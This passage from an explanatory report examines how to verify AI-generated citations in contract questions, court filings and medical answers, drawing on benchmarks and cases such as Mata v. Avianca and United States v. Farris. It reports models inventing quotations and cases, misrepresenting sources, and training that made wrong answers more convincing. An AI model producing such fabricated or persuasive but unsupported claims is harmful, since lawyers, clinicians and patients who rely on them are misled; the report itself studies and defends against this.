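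The stakes vary from claim to claim. Many mistakes do little harm, such as a wrong clause number in a note to a colleague, but others are expensive. Deloitte had to partially refund the Australian government for a report with allegedly AI-generated errors, according to the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Mistakes can also look convincing. When Surge AI, a company that builds benchmarks, gave models an insurance claim, the models placed a house inside a storm's hail zone although the map showed it outside, then presented their conclusions confidently in a clean table. An adjuster who read only the table would have no reason to doubt it.

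Being able to reconstruct an answer matters most when someone may question a decision based on it. If an auditor asks next year why the company ruled out borrowing 3.8 times its earnings, a stored citation to clause 1.1 means nobody has to search the agreement again. The record also needs the version of the agreement and the $40 million price from the director's question. Even with these details, the record shows what supports the answer but doesn't prove that anyone read the clause.

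In document question answering, the source is nearly always available because somebody supplied it. This assumption fails when a claim depends on a missing file, such as a separate fee letter, and it is weaker for claims that something is absent.

The four premises justify making every claim checkable, since the system does most of that work, but they don't show that a person should check every claim.

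### The cost of checking 20 claims

Suppose an answer about the loan makes 20 claims, each with an independent 2% chance of being unsupported. The chance that all 20 are supported is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67%. About a third of such answers therefore contain at least one unsupported claim, and the average number of unsupported claims per answer is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4.

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, readers given three paragraphs of the source took 33 seconds per correct judgement and caught about 80% of the wrong answers. At those rates, checking all 20 claims takes 11 minutes and cuts the expected number of errors from 0.4 to 0.08. The share of answers with at least one remaining error falls from 33% to 8%.

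The reader spends 11 minutes to catch 0.32 errors, or 34 minutes per error caught. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates.

| Chance that a claim is unsupported | Answers with at least one error | Errors per answer before checking | Errors per answer after checking | Minutes per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 138 |
| 2% | 33% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 34 |
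| 5% | 64% | 1.00 | 0.20 | 14 |
| 10% | 88% | 2.00 | 0.40 | 7 |

These times are probably too low for contracts, which take longer to read than news articles. They also leave out the time spent on false alarms. Irons's readers rejected about 16% of the right answers, and at that rate a reader would wrongly question about three of the 20 claims. If settling each questioned claim takes another five minutes, the total rises from 11 minutes to 28, and catching an error takes nearly an hour and a half on average.

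Errors also tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where all 20 claims depend on one definition that the search may have missed, 2% of answers contain 20 errors and the others contain none. The average is still 0.4 errors per answer, but a reader could then find the problem by checking one or two claims.

### Checking only the decisive claims

A check is worth making if

chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the check

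The cost of an error can vary far more between claims than the other quantities do. Suppose three of the 20 claims decide whether the company may borrow the money, and an error in any of them would cost $100,000, while an error in any of the other 17 would cost $50. The director's time is worth $200 an hour. These amounts are invented, and the other figures are the same as before.

| | Three decisive claims | 17 other claims |
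|---|---|---|
| Time to check | 1 min 39 s | 9 min 21 s |
| Cost of that time | $5.50 | $31 |
| Expected loss without checking | $6,000 | $17 |
| Expected loss prevented by checking | $4,800 | $14 |

Checking the 17 other claims costs more than it saves. The decisive claims still carry an expected loss of $1,200, so the director should spend the nine minutes rereading those three clauses, or have a colleague read them.

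Checking every claim makes sense when a mistake in any of them would do about the same harm, as in a table of figures that goes to investors. It is also safer when the reader can't tell which claims are decisive.

An answer may omit the claim that the decision depends on, as the wrong "Yes" citing clause 7.2(b) does. The director should therefore first list what must be true for the company to borrow the money, then look for each item in the answer. The list would include "This purchase is a Material Acquisition", which the answer doesn't state.

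### How reliable current models are

The best-known reliability figures can't replace the assumed 2%, because they measure something else. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

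The rate is the share of wrong guesses among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed wrong on 11% of the other 42%, so only about 5% of its responses were wrong guesses.

Models answer the test's 3,000 open questions from memory, without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. A model that guesses in this test may also guess when a contract's definition is missing, but the test doesn't measure that. Results also depend heavily on the method, even among tests of factual errors. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own figure for GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2% in early versions of its launch post and 2% a few hours later.

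GDP.pdf, a benchmark of 100 questions about long professional documents, is a closer match. An answer counts as fully correct only if it meets every listed criterion. The table combines Artificial Analysis's guessing rates with results from Surge AI's *GDP.pdf Leaderboard*.

| Model | Guesses from memory when it doesn't know (%) | Document answers that are fully correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | 28.4 |
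| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 30.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 34.2 |

Of the three models, the one that guesses least from memory has the lowest document score, although with 100 questions the differences may be due to chance. The guessing rate is therefore a poor basis for choosing a contract tool.

The document scores look alarming partly because the benchmark includes only questions that at least two frontier models had failed, and because an answer fails if it misses a single criterion. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria for a question about a genetic disorder but failed because it listed a related syndrome as a separate subtype.

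GDP.pdf also offers a rough test of whether errors are independent. Surge AI reports that GPT-5.5 met 77% of the criteria on average and got 25% of the answers fully correct. If each question had 11 criteria and errors were independent, only about 5% of the answers would have been fully correct. The number of criteria may vary between questions, but the gap suggests that errors cluster in the harder questions.

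The length of the text also affects how much verification an answer needs. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 35 models with questions about things that didn't exist in the documents. With 32,000 tokens of text, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. With 200,000 tokens, the best rate was 10.25%. These figures reflect each model's most favourable settings, but the best performers were open models that are now old.

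None of these tests gives the share of unsupported claims for a particular product and set of documents. A builder or buyer has to measure that with an audit.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficient AI makes lawyers, the more they need to verify its output by hand, so its net value to them is often negligible.

Whether this holds depends on how long checking takes compared with doing the work by hand. Suppose a lawyer would need an hour to answer a question about the loan, and a tool gives a 20-claim answer in two minutes. Checking every claim against its passage takes 11 minutes, so the lawyer saves 47 minutes. With the false alarms, checking takes 28 minutes and the lawyer saves 30. If the tool cites only "sections 1 and 7", and reading both takes 50 minutes, the lawyer saves 8. Precise citations therefore weaken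 the paradox, at least for claims that can be settled by reading a passage.

The paradox is more convincing when the lawyer also has to confirm that the answer is complete. Citations don't show relevant clauses that the tool missed, so the lawyer may have to search the agreement almost as thoroughly as they would without the tool.

Yuvaraj offers the paradox as a hypothesis. In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner objects that the paradox lacks new empirical evidence and that firms adopt these tools to save time on parts of a case. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the paradox but describes verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. That fits the calculation above, in which most claims weren't worth checking.

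Part of the burden of verification comes from not knowing how reliable a tool is. *From Process to Evidence* argues that a lawyer who can't test a tool has no basis for checking less, and must either verify everything or take a significant risk. Testing the tool on the kinds of questions the firm handles would provide that basis. But a tool can do well on one task and badly on another, and its performance can change even when its version name doesn't, so the firm would have to repeat the tests.

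### Better models and careless readers

Better models reduce the need for checking. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the reader spends 138 minutes per error caught, or about $460 at $200 an hour, so skipping routine claims would be reasonable. The three decisive claims would still be worth checking, because each check costs less than $2 and prevents an expected loss of $400.

This assumes that readers stay equally alert, but they may grow careless as errors become rare. If the failure rate fell from 2% to 0.5% and the share of errors that readers caught fell from 80% to 20%, the average answer would still have 0.08 errors after review. The company would have paid for a better model without getting more reliable decisions. Planting a few known errors among the answers would show whether readers are still catching them.

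The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's explanation helps someone judge whether its answer is right. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest on this measure, mostly because of their wrong answers. Training a small model on people's preferences also made its errors more convincing. On a set of arithmetic problems, raters' accuracy on wrong answers that had been hard to catch without an explanation fell from 72% to 60%.

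The raters in these tests were models, which Zhu and colleagues had compared with 19 students on a sample of mathematics problems. Adding outside information, such as the results of a fact-check, helped the raters, but rewording the explanations in a different style didn't. A passage from the source is also outside information, which is a reason to expect citations to remain useful as models improve, though the study didn't test citations.

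### False assurance and outdated sources

Citations can do harm if readers treat them as proof that somebody has checked the answer. A director who would have looked up the definition may stop doing so once every sentence has a citation, though one who would never have looked loses little. It is unclear which case is more common, so an interface shouldn't label a claim "verified" just because it has a citation. It could instead show which passages a person has opened and confirmed.

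Checking citations also can't reveal that the source is wrong or outdated, as when nobody has given the system an amendment. The director has to check for this separately, once per document instead of once per claim, by confirming that the file is the signed version and asking the company's lawyers for a list of amendments. Citations help a little, because they show which file the answer came from.

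### Using a second model to check

A second model could check all 20 claims in seconds, but it would make mistakes too. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested systems on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. The best system's F1 score for finding the errors was 68.8%, and misrepresented content was the hardest kind to detect. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* reports Yuvaraj's view that automated checks don't remove the burden of verification, because the checking system may have the same weaknesses.

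A second model can still reduce the number of claims a person has to check. Suppose it flags 80% of the unsupported claims and 10% of the supported ones. A person who reads only the flagged claims checks an average of 2.3 per answer, which takes 75 seconds instead of 11 minutes. If the person catches 80% of the unsupported claims they read, the expected number left in each answer falls from 0.4 to 0.14. Checking every claim at the same catch rate would reduce it to 0.08.

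That tradeoff is good for the 17 minor claims but poor for the three decisive ones, because relying on the model would save the director little more than a minute, and the director would never see the errors it missed. The director should read those three clauses whether or not the model flags them.

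## Legal documents and court filings

Lawyers cited exact passages long before language models existed. In countries whose courts follow precedent, such as the United States and England, a legal argument depends largely on what earlier courts decided, so the judge and the other side must be able to look up those decisions. The US citation "715 F.3d 975, 985" gives the volume (715), the series of law reports (the Federal Reporter, third series), the page where the case begins (975) and the page that supports the point (985). Lawyers call the last number a pincite. English judges number the paragraphs of their judgments, and lawyers cite those numbers instead of pages. Lawyers cite statutes and contracts by section or clause.

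A judgment includes the facts, the arguments of both sides and sometimes the views of judges who disagreed, as well as the court's decision. Without a pincite, which gives the exact page or paragraph, the reader has to search through all of it. *Who Checks the Citations?* describes an Ohio case in which the court warned a lawyer that it would disregard case citations without pincites.

### Four checks on a legal citation

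A lawyer who gets a citation from a model should check four things, in this order:

1. The authority (the case, statute or rule) exists.
2. The quoted words are in it.
3. It supports the proposition.
4. It is still good law, and it applies in the court that will read the filing.

Doing the checks in this order saves time, because a reader who finds that a case doesn't exist doesn't need to look for later decisions about it. A citation that opens the exact passage helps much more with some checks than with others.

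| Check | What a link to the passage does | What the lawyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Opens the authority | Confirm that the text comes from an independent source |
| Quotation | Shows the words in place | Look for omitted words that change the meaning |
| Support | Shows where to start reading | Confirm that the court itself decided this, and on what facts |
| Good law | Almost nothing | Look for later decisions and amendments, and check which courts the authority binds |

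The first check requires a source that the model didn't write. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned them, they filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes some of the free tools that lawyers can now use for this check.

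The third check takes legal judgement. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a test of legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) report that Westlaw's tool credited a court with recognizing players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The cited opinion contains nearly those words, but the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the company that runs the game. A highlight that started at "recognize" would have left out who made the promise.

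For the fourth check, lawyers use a citator, a service that lists later decisions about a case and warns if a court has overruled it. Westlaw's citator is called KeyCite. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition will pass a KeyCite search, so the fourth check can't replace the third.

Checking only the linked case can also miss outdated law. In another of Magesh's examples, LexisNexis's tool described the constitutional test for abortion laws and linked to a case that had not been overruled. But the tool had taken the test from that case's account of *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The lawyer has to run the citator on every authority the claim depends on, including those that the linked case only describes.

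### The errors in United States v. Farris

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns briefs that passed the first check and failed the next two. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing a sentencing adjustment for having a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which drafted the main brief. The lawyer then worked on the draft for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

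The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that appeared in none of the cited sources, and two cases that the briefs had misrepresented.

| What the brief contained | What the judges found | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| A quotation from the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, that mere presence or knowledge is not enough | The words are not there | Quotation |
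| A quotation from *Washington*, that facilitating a crime without making decisions is not enough | The words are not there | Quotation |
| A quotation from *Anthony*, that nobody had shown the defendant supervised anyone | The words are not there, and the defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor | Quotation |
| The claim that *Washington* reversed a similar adjustment | The court upheld it | Support |
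| The claim that *Anthony* struck down an adjustment because the defendant supervised nobody | The court did so because of a counting rule that was irrelevant to Farris | Support |

Searching the three sources for the quoted words would have exposed the first three errors in a few minutes, without any legal judgement. The other two are harder to catch. The brief cited page 985 of *Washington*, but the judges cite pages 983 and 984 for the decision to uphold the adjustment, so a lawyer who opened only the cited page might have missed that decision. In *Anthony*, the court did strike down the adjustment, so a lawyer who checked only the outcome would have approved the claim. The court's reason is on pages 700 and 701, and the defendant's concession is on page 698.

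Links to passages would therefore have made three of the errors obvious and given the lawyer a starting point for the other two. The opinion doesn't mention whether CoCounsel's draft contained such links, so we can't tell whether the lawyer ignored them or never had them.

The judges did not accept that citing real authorities excused the false quotations. The court removed the lawyer from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him to its chief judge for possible discipline. It also sent the opinion to the Kentucky Bar Association. The lawyer had practised for 40 years without being disciplined. Farris had to wait longer for his appeal because a new lawyer needed to write new briefs.

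Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in his filing didn't exist. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, which also needed correcting. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500.

### The 2024 test of legal research tools

Farris's lawyer used a product from a trusted legal publisher, and such products had already done poorly in an independent test. Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three research tools that retrieve legal documents before answering. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they couldn't choose them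 to suit the results.

They call a correct answer misgrounded if it misinterprets the source it cites for a key claim or if that source doesn't apply. A source from the wrong jurisdiction, for instance, doesn't apply even if its words match the claim. An answer is hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, and incomplete if it doesn't address the question or gives no citation for its key claims.

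| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19 | 62 | Over 1 in 6 | 175 |

These rates count wrong answers as well as bad citations, so they don't measure citation failure alone. They also make Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was, because it gave so few complete answers. Among complete answers, about 21% of Lexis's were hallucinated, compared with about 44% of Westlaw's and roughly half of Ask Practical Law AI's.

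Length explains part of the difference between Lexis and Westlaw, because one false statement makes an answer count as hallucinated. If errors were spread evenly through the text and a 219-word answer had a 17% chance of containing one, a 350-word answer would have a 26% chance. That increase is a little over half of the gap between 17% and 33%.

The publishers disputed the results. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) recounts that Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, at first refused the researchers access to its main research tool, and critics faulted the first version of the study for leaving that tool out. The company then granted access, and the tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three. According to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests showed a lower rate, and offered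 to work with Stanford on benchmarks. LexisNexis replied that it promised real linked citations, not perfect answers. That promise covers only the first of the four checks. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about the opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it cited a real case that another judge had decided.

The study is now out of date. LexisNexis released a new assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. No independent test of either seems to have been published. Errors still occurred with CoCounsel in *Farris*, but a single case isn't enough to estimate how often they occur.

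### Newer tests

Recent independent tests have used general-purpose models instead of the publishers' products. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested eight generations of ChatGPT models by having them draft legal documents from the same 92 prompts, then looking up more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.2% for a GPT-4o model from 2024 but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates exclude other errors, such as false quotations and misrepresented cases.

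The researchers also tested how well models check citations. With access to legal databases, GPT-5 caught 95% of altered quotations, 83% of misrepresented cases and 53% of wrong pincites. Pincites were difficult partly because free databases often lack page numbers. Judging from GPT-5's overall scores, only about 41% of the citations it flagged were wrong, so a lawyer would have to sort through many false alarms.

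In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested what models do when the right authority is missing. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and the model had to choose the right description from a list. When the right description was always on the list, the best text-generating model chose it 88% of the time. Demir then replaced the right description in 1,670 questions and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models chose a wrong description in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models that Demir ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models may do better.

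Demir also tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these chose a wrong description in 30% of the same questions, but rejected the right one in 26% of cases where it was available. Accepting an answer only when two models of different types agreed halved wrong citations and left the remaining questions for a person. This is sensible for a court filing, where an unnecessary lookup takes a few minutes but a wrong citation can get a lawyer removed from the case.

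### The duty to verify

Lawyers can leave some minor claims in an internal memo unchecked, because checking them often takes more effort than it saves, as argued in the earlier section on deciding how much to verify. They can't do this in a court filing. In *Farris*, the judges wrote that lawyers who rely on AI must examine the accuracy of every citation they present.

In US federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, certifies after a reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The court can impose penalties on a signer who did not make that inquiry. Rule 11 doesn't govern criminal appeals like Farris's, so the Sixth Circuit relied on lawyers' professional duties of competence and candour.

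The American Bar Association applied those duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. How much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task, but before filing anything in court, lawyers must review the model's output and correct its errors, including any failure to cite controlling authority. The opinion is guidance, and the states set the binding rules.

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde*, which the High Court issued in June 2025 after lawyers in two cases relied on fictitious authorities. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as official databases of legislation and judgments, before using them in their work. The same applies to lawyers who rely on research that somebody else did with AI. Penalties range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases,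 referral to the police.

US courts and regulators have become more specific in 2026 about the duty to check filings. In February, the Fifth Circuit (2026) treated fabricated quotations as an abuse of the court process, and in April the *Farris* judges added that a lawyer can't leave the checking of an AI draft to unspecified "staff". Demir reports that the State Bar of California has proposed an explicit duty to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate. A proposal in Texas would have anyone who signs a filing represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

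A lawyer can also break these rules without using a chatbot. An English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case to the High Court this year, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response to an internet search.

### What the count of court cases shows

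Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known record of such incidents. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the record covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, and a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. His categories are close to the four checks and include fabricated authorities, false quotations, misrepresented authorities and outdated law.

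The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If there were 100,000 such filings, 2,334 cases would be 2.3% of them; if there were 10 million, they would be 0.02%. The count also leaves out errors that the court missed or didn't mention. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

The trend is also hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At the current pace the fourth quarter would end with about 200 cases, although late reports will probably raise that figure. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he doesn't consider the problem major. But 2026 is still the worst year so far. Langham (2026) counts 668 US cases recorded by late July, compared with 524 in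 all of 2025. The pace of recording may also affect the counts, since Charlotin told Bloomberg Government, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that maintaining the database was starting to feel like too much.

A falling count could also mean that the errors have become harder to detect. A clerk can catch an invented case with one search but has to read a real case to learn that a brief misrepresents it. Demir found that 933 of the 2,203 matters recorded at the time, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. Courts probably miss more errors of this kind than invented cases, so the true share may be higher.

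Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% of the entries in a separate UK collection as involving people without a lawyer and 18% as involving lawyers or their firms. He warns that these shares don't show which group makes mistakes more often, because they depend on how often each group uses AI and how closely judges check that group's filings.

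### Contract review

The four checks also work for contracts, with some changes. The clause must be in the signed version, the quotation must match its wording, the clause must support the claim, and no amendment or side letter can have changed it. No citator exists for private contracts, so somebody has to collect all the documents for the last check.

The third check is hard because definitions and exceptions can be far from the clause they affect, as in the loan agreement, where the deciding threshold is in clause 1.1. Some exceptions are easy to find because the main clause refers to them. Clause 7.2(a) begins "Except as clause 7.2(b) provides", and software can follow that reference. But a schedule might begin "Despite clause 7.2" when clause 7.2 contains no reference to the schedule. A system therefore has to search the whole agreement and every amendment for references to the clause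 it cites.

The usual benchmarks, such as CUAD and ContractNLI, which Demir describes, test only parts of this work. CUAD tests whether a system can find the clauses lawyers look for, and ContractNLI tests whether it can tell if a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. A system could do well on CUAD by finding clause 7.2(b) and still wrongly tell the finance director that debt may reach 3.8 times earnings.

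### Lawyers as checkers

No published experiment seems to have measured how often lawyers catch planted errors in a model's legal work, or whether links to passages help them. In one of the closest studies, described in *From Process to Evidence*, law professors compared AI answers about contract law with answers from other professors and generally preferred the AI's. That study had an educational purpose and measured which answers the professors preferred, not how well they checked them.

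*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) addresses the problem more directly. A deposition is sworn testimony given before trial, and lawyers cite the transcript by page and line. The researchers accept that a model's summary will contain errors and try to show the reader which facts it omitted and which of its claims lack support.

Magesh's study provides some indirect evidence of how difficult these judgements are. A fourth person, using written instructions, re-graded 48 of the answers as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated, and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time. Experts grading carefully, without a court deadline, can therefore disagree on about one answer in seven.

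Court records show some of the reasons lawyers don't check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* lists cases in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. But Farris's lawyer spent six hours on the draft of his main brief, so time spent editing is weak evidence that anyone has opened the sources.

The same researchers' checking system also found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before language models were available. A firm that wants to know whether AI has made its filings less accurate should therefore audit some of its older briefs in the same way.

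## Medical records, guidelines and research

Clinicians ask models two kinds of question, which need different kinds of citation. Some are about published evidence, such as guidelines, trials and drug labels. Others are about one patient's record, which can contain hundreds of notes, test results and prescriptions.

| | Published evidence | One patient's record |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | The usual dose is 500 mg twice a day. | The latest kidney test was abnormal. |
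| What a citation must identify | The document, its version, the passage and the patients it covers | The patient, the note or result, its author and its date |
| What can mislead a reader | An exclusion elsewhere in the document, or a newer version | Copied text, a changed dose, a negated finding or a wrong date |

### A dose that excludes the patient

Many treatment decisions need both the patient's record and a guideline. Suppose a doctor asks what dose of an antibiotic to give a patient with a bladder infection. The hospital's guideline recommends 500 mg twice a day for adults, but two paragraphs later it excludes patients with an eGFR below 30 (eGFR is a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter blood). The patient's latest recorded eGFR is 22, so the recommendation does not apply.

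A system might answer "Give 500 mg twice a day" and highlight the dosing sentence in its source. That sentence supports the claim that the usual adult dose is 500 mg, but not the advice to give it to this patient. The kidneys clear many drugs from the body, so a normal dose can build up to a harmful level in a patient with kidney failure. A doctor who sees that the highlighted sentence matches the drug, infection and dose has little reason to read further.

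Citing the whole paragraph wouldn't help, because the exclusion is outside it. A safer answer makes three claims and cites each one:

- The usual adult dose is 500 mg twice a day (guideline, section 4, paragraph 1).
- This dose doesn't apply to patients with an eGFR below 30 (guideline, section 4, paragraph 3).
- This patient's eGFR was 22 on March 3 (laboratory report).

If a patient has a condition that the guideline excludes from its usual dose, the answer should state that this dose doesn't apply and whether the guideline gives another. The system has to find the exclusions in the guideline and then look up each excluded condition in the record. If an exclusion depends on kidney function and the record has no kidney test, the system should report that the test is missing instead of treating the result as normal.

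### How well models cite medical sources

The best-known test of medical citations is SourceCheckup, which Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, used on seven models. It works in four steps:

1. A model writes questions based on medical reference texts.
2. The model under test answers each question and lists its sources.
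3. Software splits the answer into statements and downloads the sources.
4. A model judge decides whether any of the sources supports each statement.

In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors on 88% of these judgements.

The published study covers 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one statement that their sources didn't fully support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of answers weren't fully supported. Unsupported statements cluster here too. If they occurred independently, only 17% of answers with five statements would be fully supported, compared with the just over half of all answers that were.

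These models date from 2024 or earlier, but a test from September 2026 also found many unsupported statements. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google and examined the AI Overviews it returned. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview included advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended.

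The support rate is a rough estimate. A small model judged whether statements were supported, and people who checked 100 of its judgements counted 13 more statements as supported than it had. Agnoli and colleagues corrected for such errors, but about half of all statements either had no citation or cited pages that the software couldn't read. The questions were also longer than most searches, at 44 words on average. These factors may help explain why the result is so much worse than in the earlier study of AI Overviews on other topics, where one claim in nine lacked support.

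Overviews were least likely to have citations when they answered high-risk questions, which included possible emergencies. Of these overviews, 17.6% cited nothing, compared with 6.4% of those answering low-risk questions.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against criteria physicians had written for each question. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate, so a hospital has to measure accuracy and support separately.

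### The tools that doctors use

The OpenEvidence assistant answers clinical questions from medical literature, with citations. The company says more than 40% of US physicians consult it daily, and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of early evaluations, repeats this figure.

OpenEvidence's references appear to be real. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined 4,979 of them in *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties* and found no confirmed fabrications. They checked whether the references exist, which is also what lawyers check first, but not whether the references support the claims.

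In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 without knowing which system had written which answer. The physicians preferred OpenEvidence on all five measures, including source quality and ease of verification. On source quality, its share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 39 percentage points.

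But the study measured only whether answers looked verifiable. In the main analysis, physicians saw the answers without their citations, so they could judge the sources only from what the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline. A smaller group who saw the citations gave similar ratings, but the median comparison took 127 seconds, which leaves little time to read two answers and open their sources. Physicians also barely agreed on which answer was easier to verify (kappa = 0.09).

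OpenEvidence also supplied the main set of questions and ran the survey. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. Feng and colleagues mention a smaller study that found that general models performed better. JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, reports that OpenEvidence called for the retraction of another comparison, in *Nature Medicine*, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest. Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of how often OpenEvidence's sources support its claims.

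General models can still invent references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* tested GPT-5 on an exam for trainee orthopaedic surgeons, and the model scored as well as or better than senior trainees. But it fabricated or misrepresented a third of its references, even for some correct answers with sound reasoning.

A reference can also be too vague to check. For *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), researchers gave models 36 rare-disease scenarios and checked the answers for PubMed identifiers, the numbers that lead to individual medical papers. Without added retrieval, four models gave no relevant identifiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave references in the form "Wolfe et al., 2016", and a PubMed search for that reference returned over 600 results. The researchers estimate that finding the right paper from such a reference takes two to five minutes per claim.

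*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which a model must back its clinical claims with word-for-word quotes. Software checks that each quote is exact, and a model judge decides whether it supports the claim. In the antibiotic example, the dosing sentence would pass the software check, but the judge should reject it.

### Checking text against a patient's record

When a model summarizes a hospital stay, its sources are the patient's notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, built a system that checks such summaries claim by claim:

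1. Llama 3.1 70B splits the summary into claims and the patient's notes into facts.
2. For each claim, a search retrieves up to 50 related facts, along with the date and type of the notes they came from.
3. The model labels the claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", and explains why.

VeriFact labels a claim "not supported" if the record contradicts it or only partly supports it, and "not addressed" if the record doesn't mention the matter. For example, one summary said that a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported".

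To test the system, Chung and colleagues took 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. Each patient had one summary written by a doctor and another by a model. Three clinicians labelled every statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need 73 minutes to check the 30 claims in the short summary about septic shock, though links to the right notes could save much of that time.

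The table shows the results for the summaries written by a model. The last column is derived from the second.

| Unit checked | Clinicians agree with each other (%) | VeriFact agrees with the final label (%) | Clinicians agree with the majority (%), derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5 | 88.8 | 94 |
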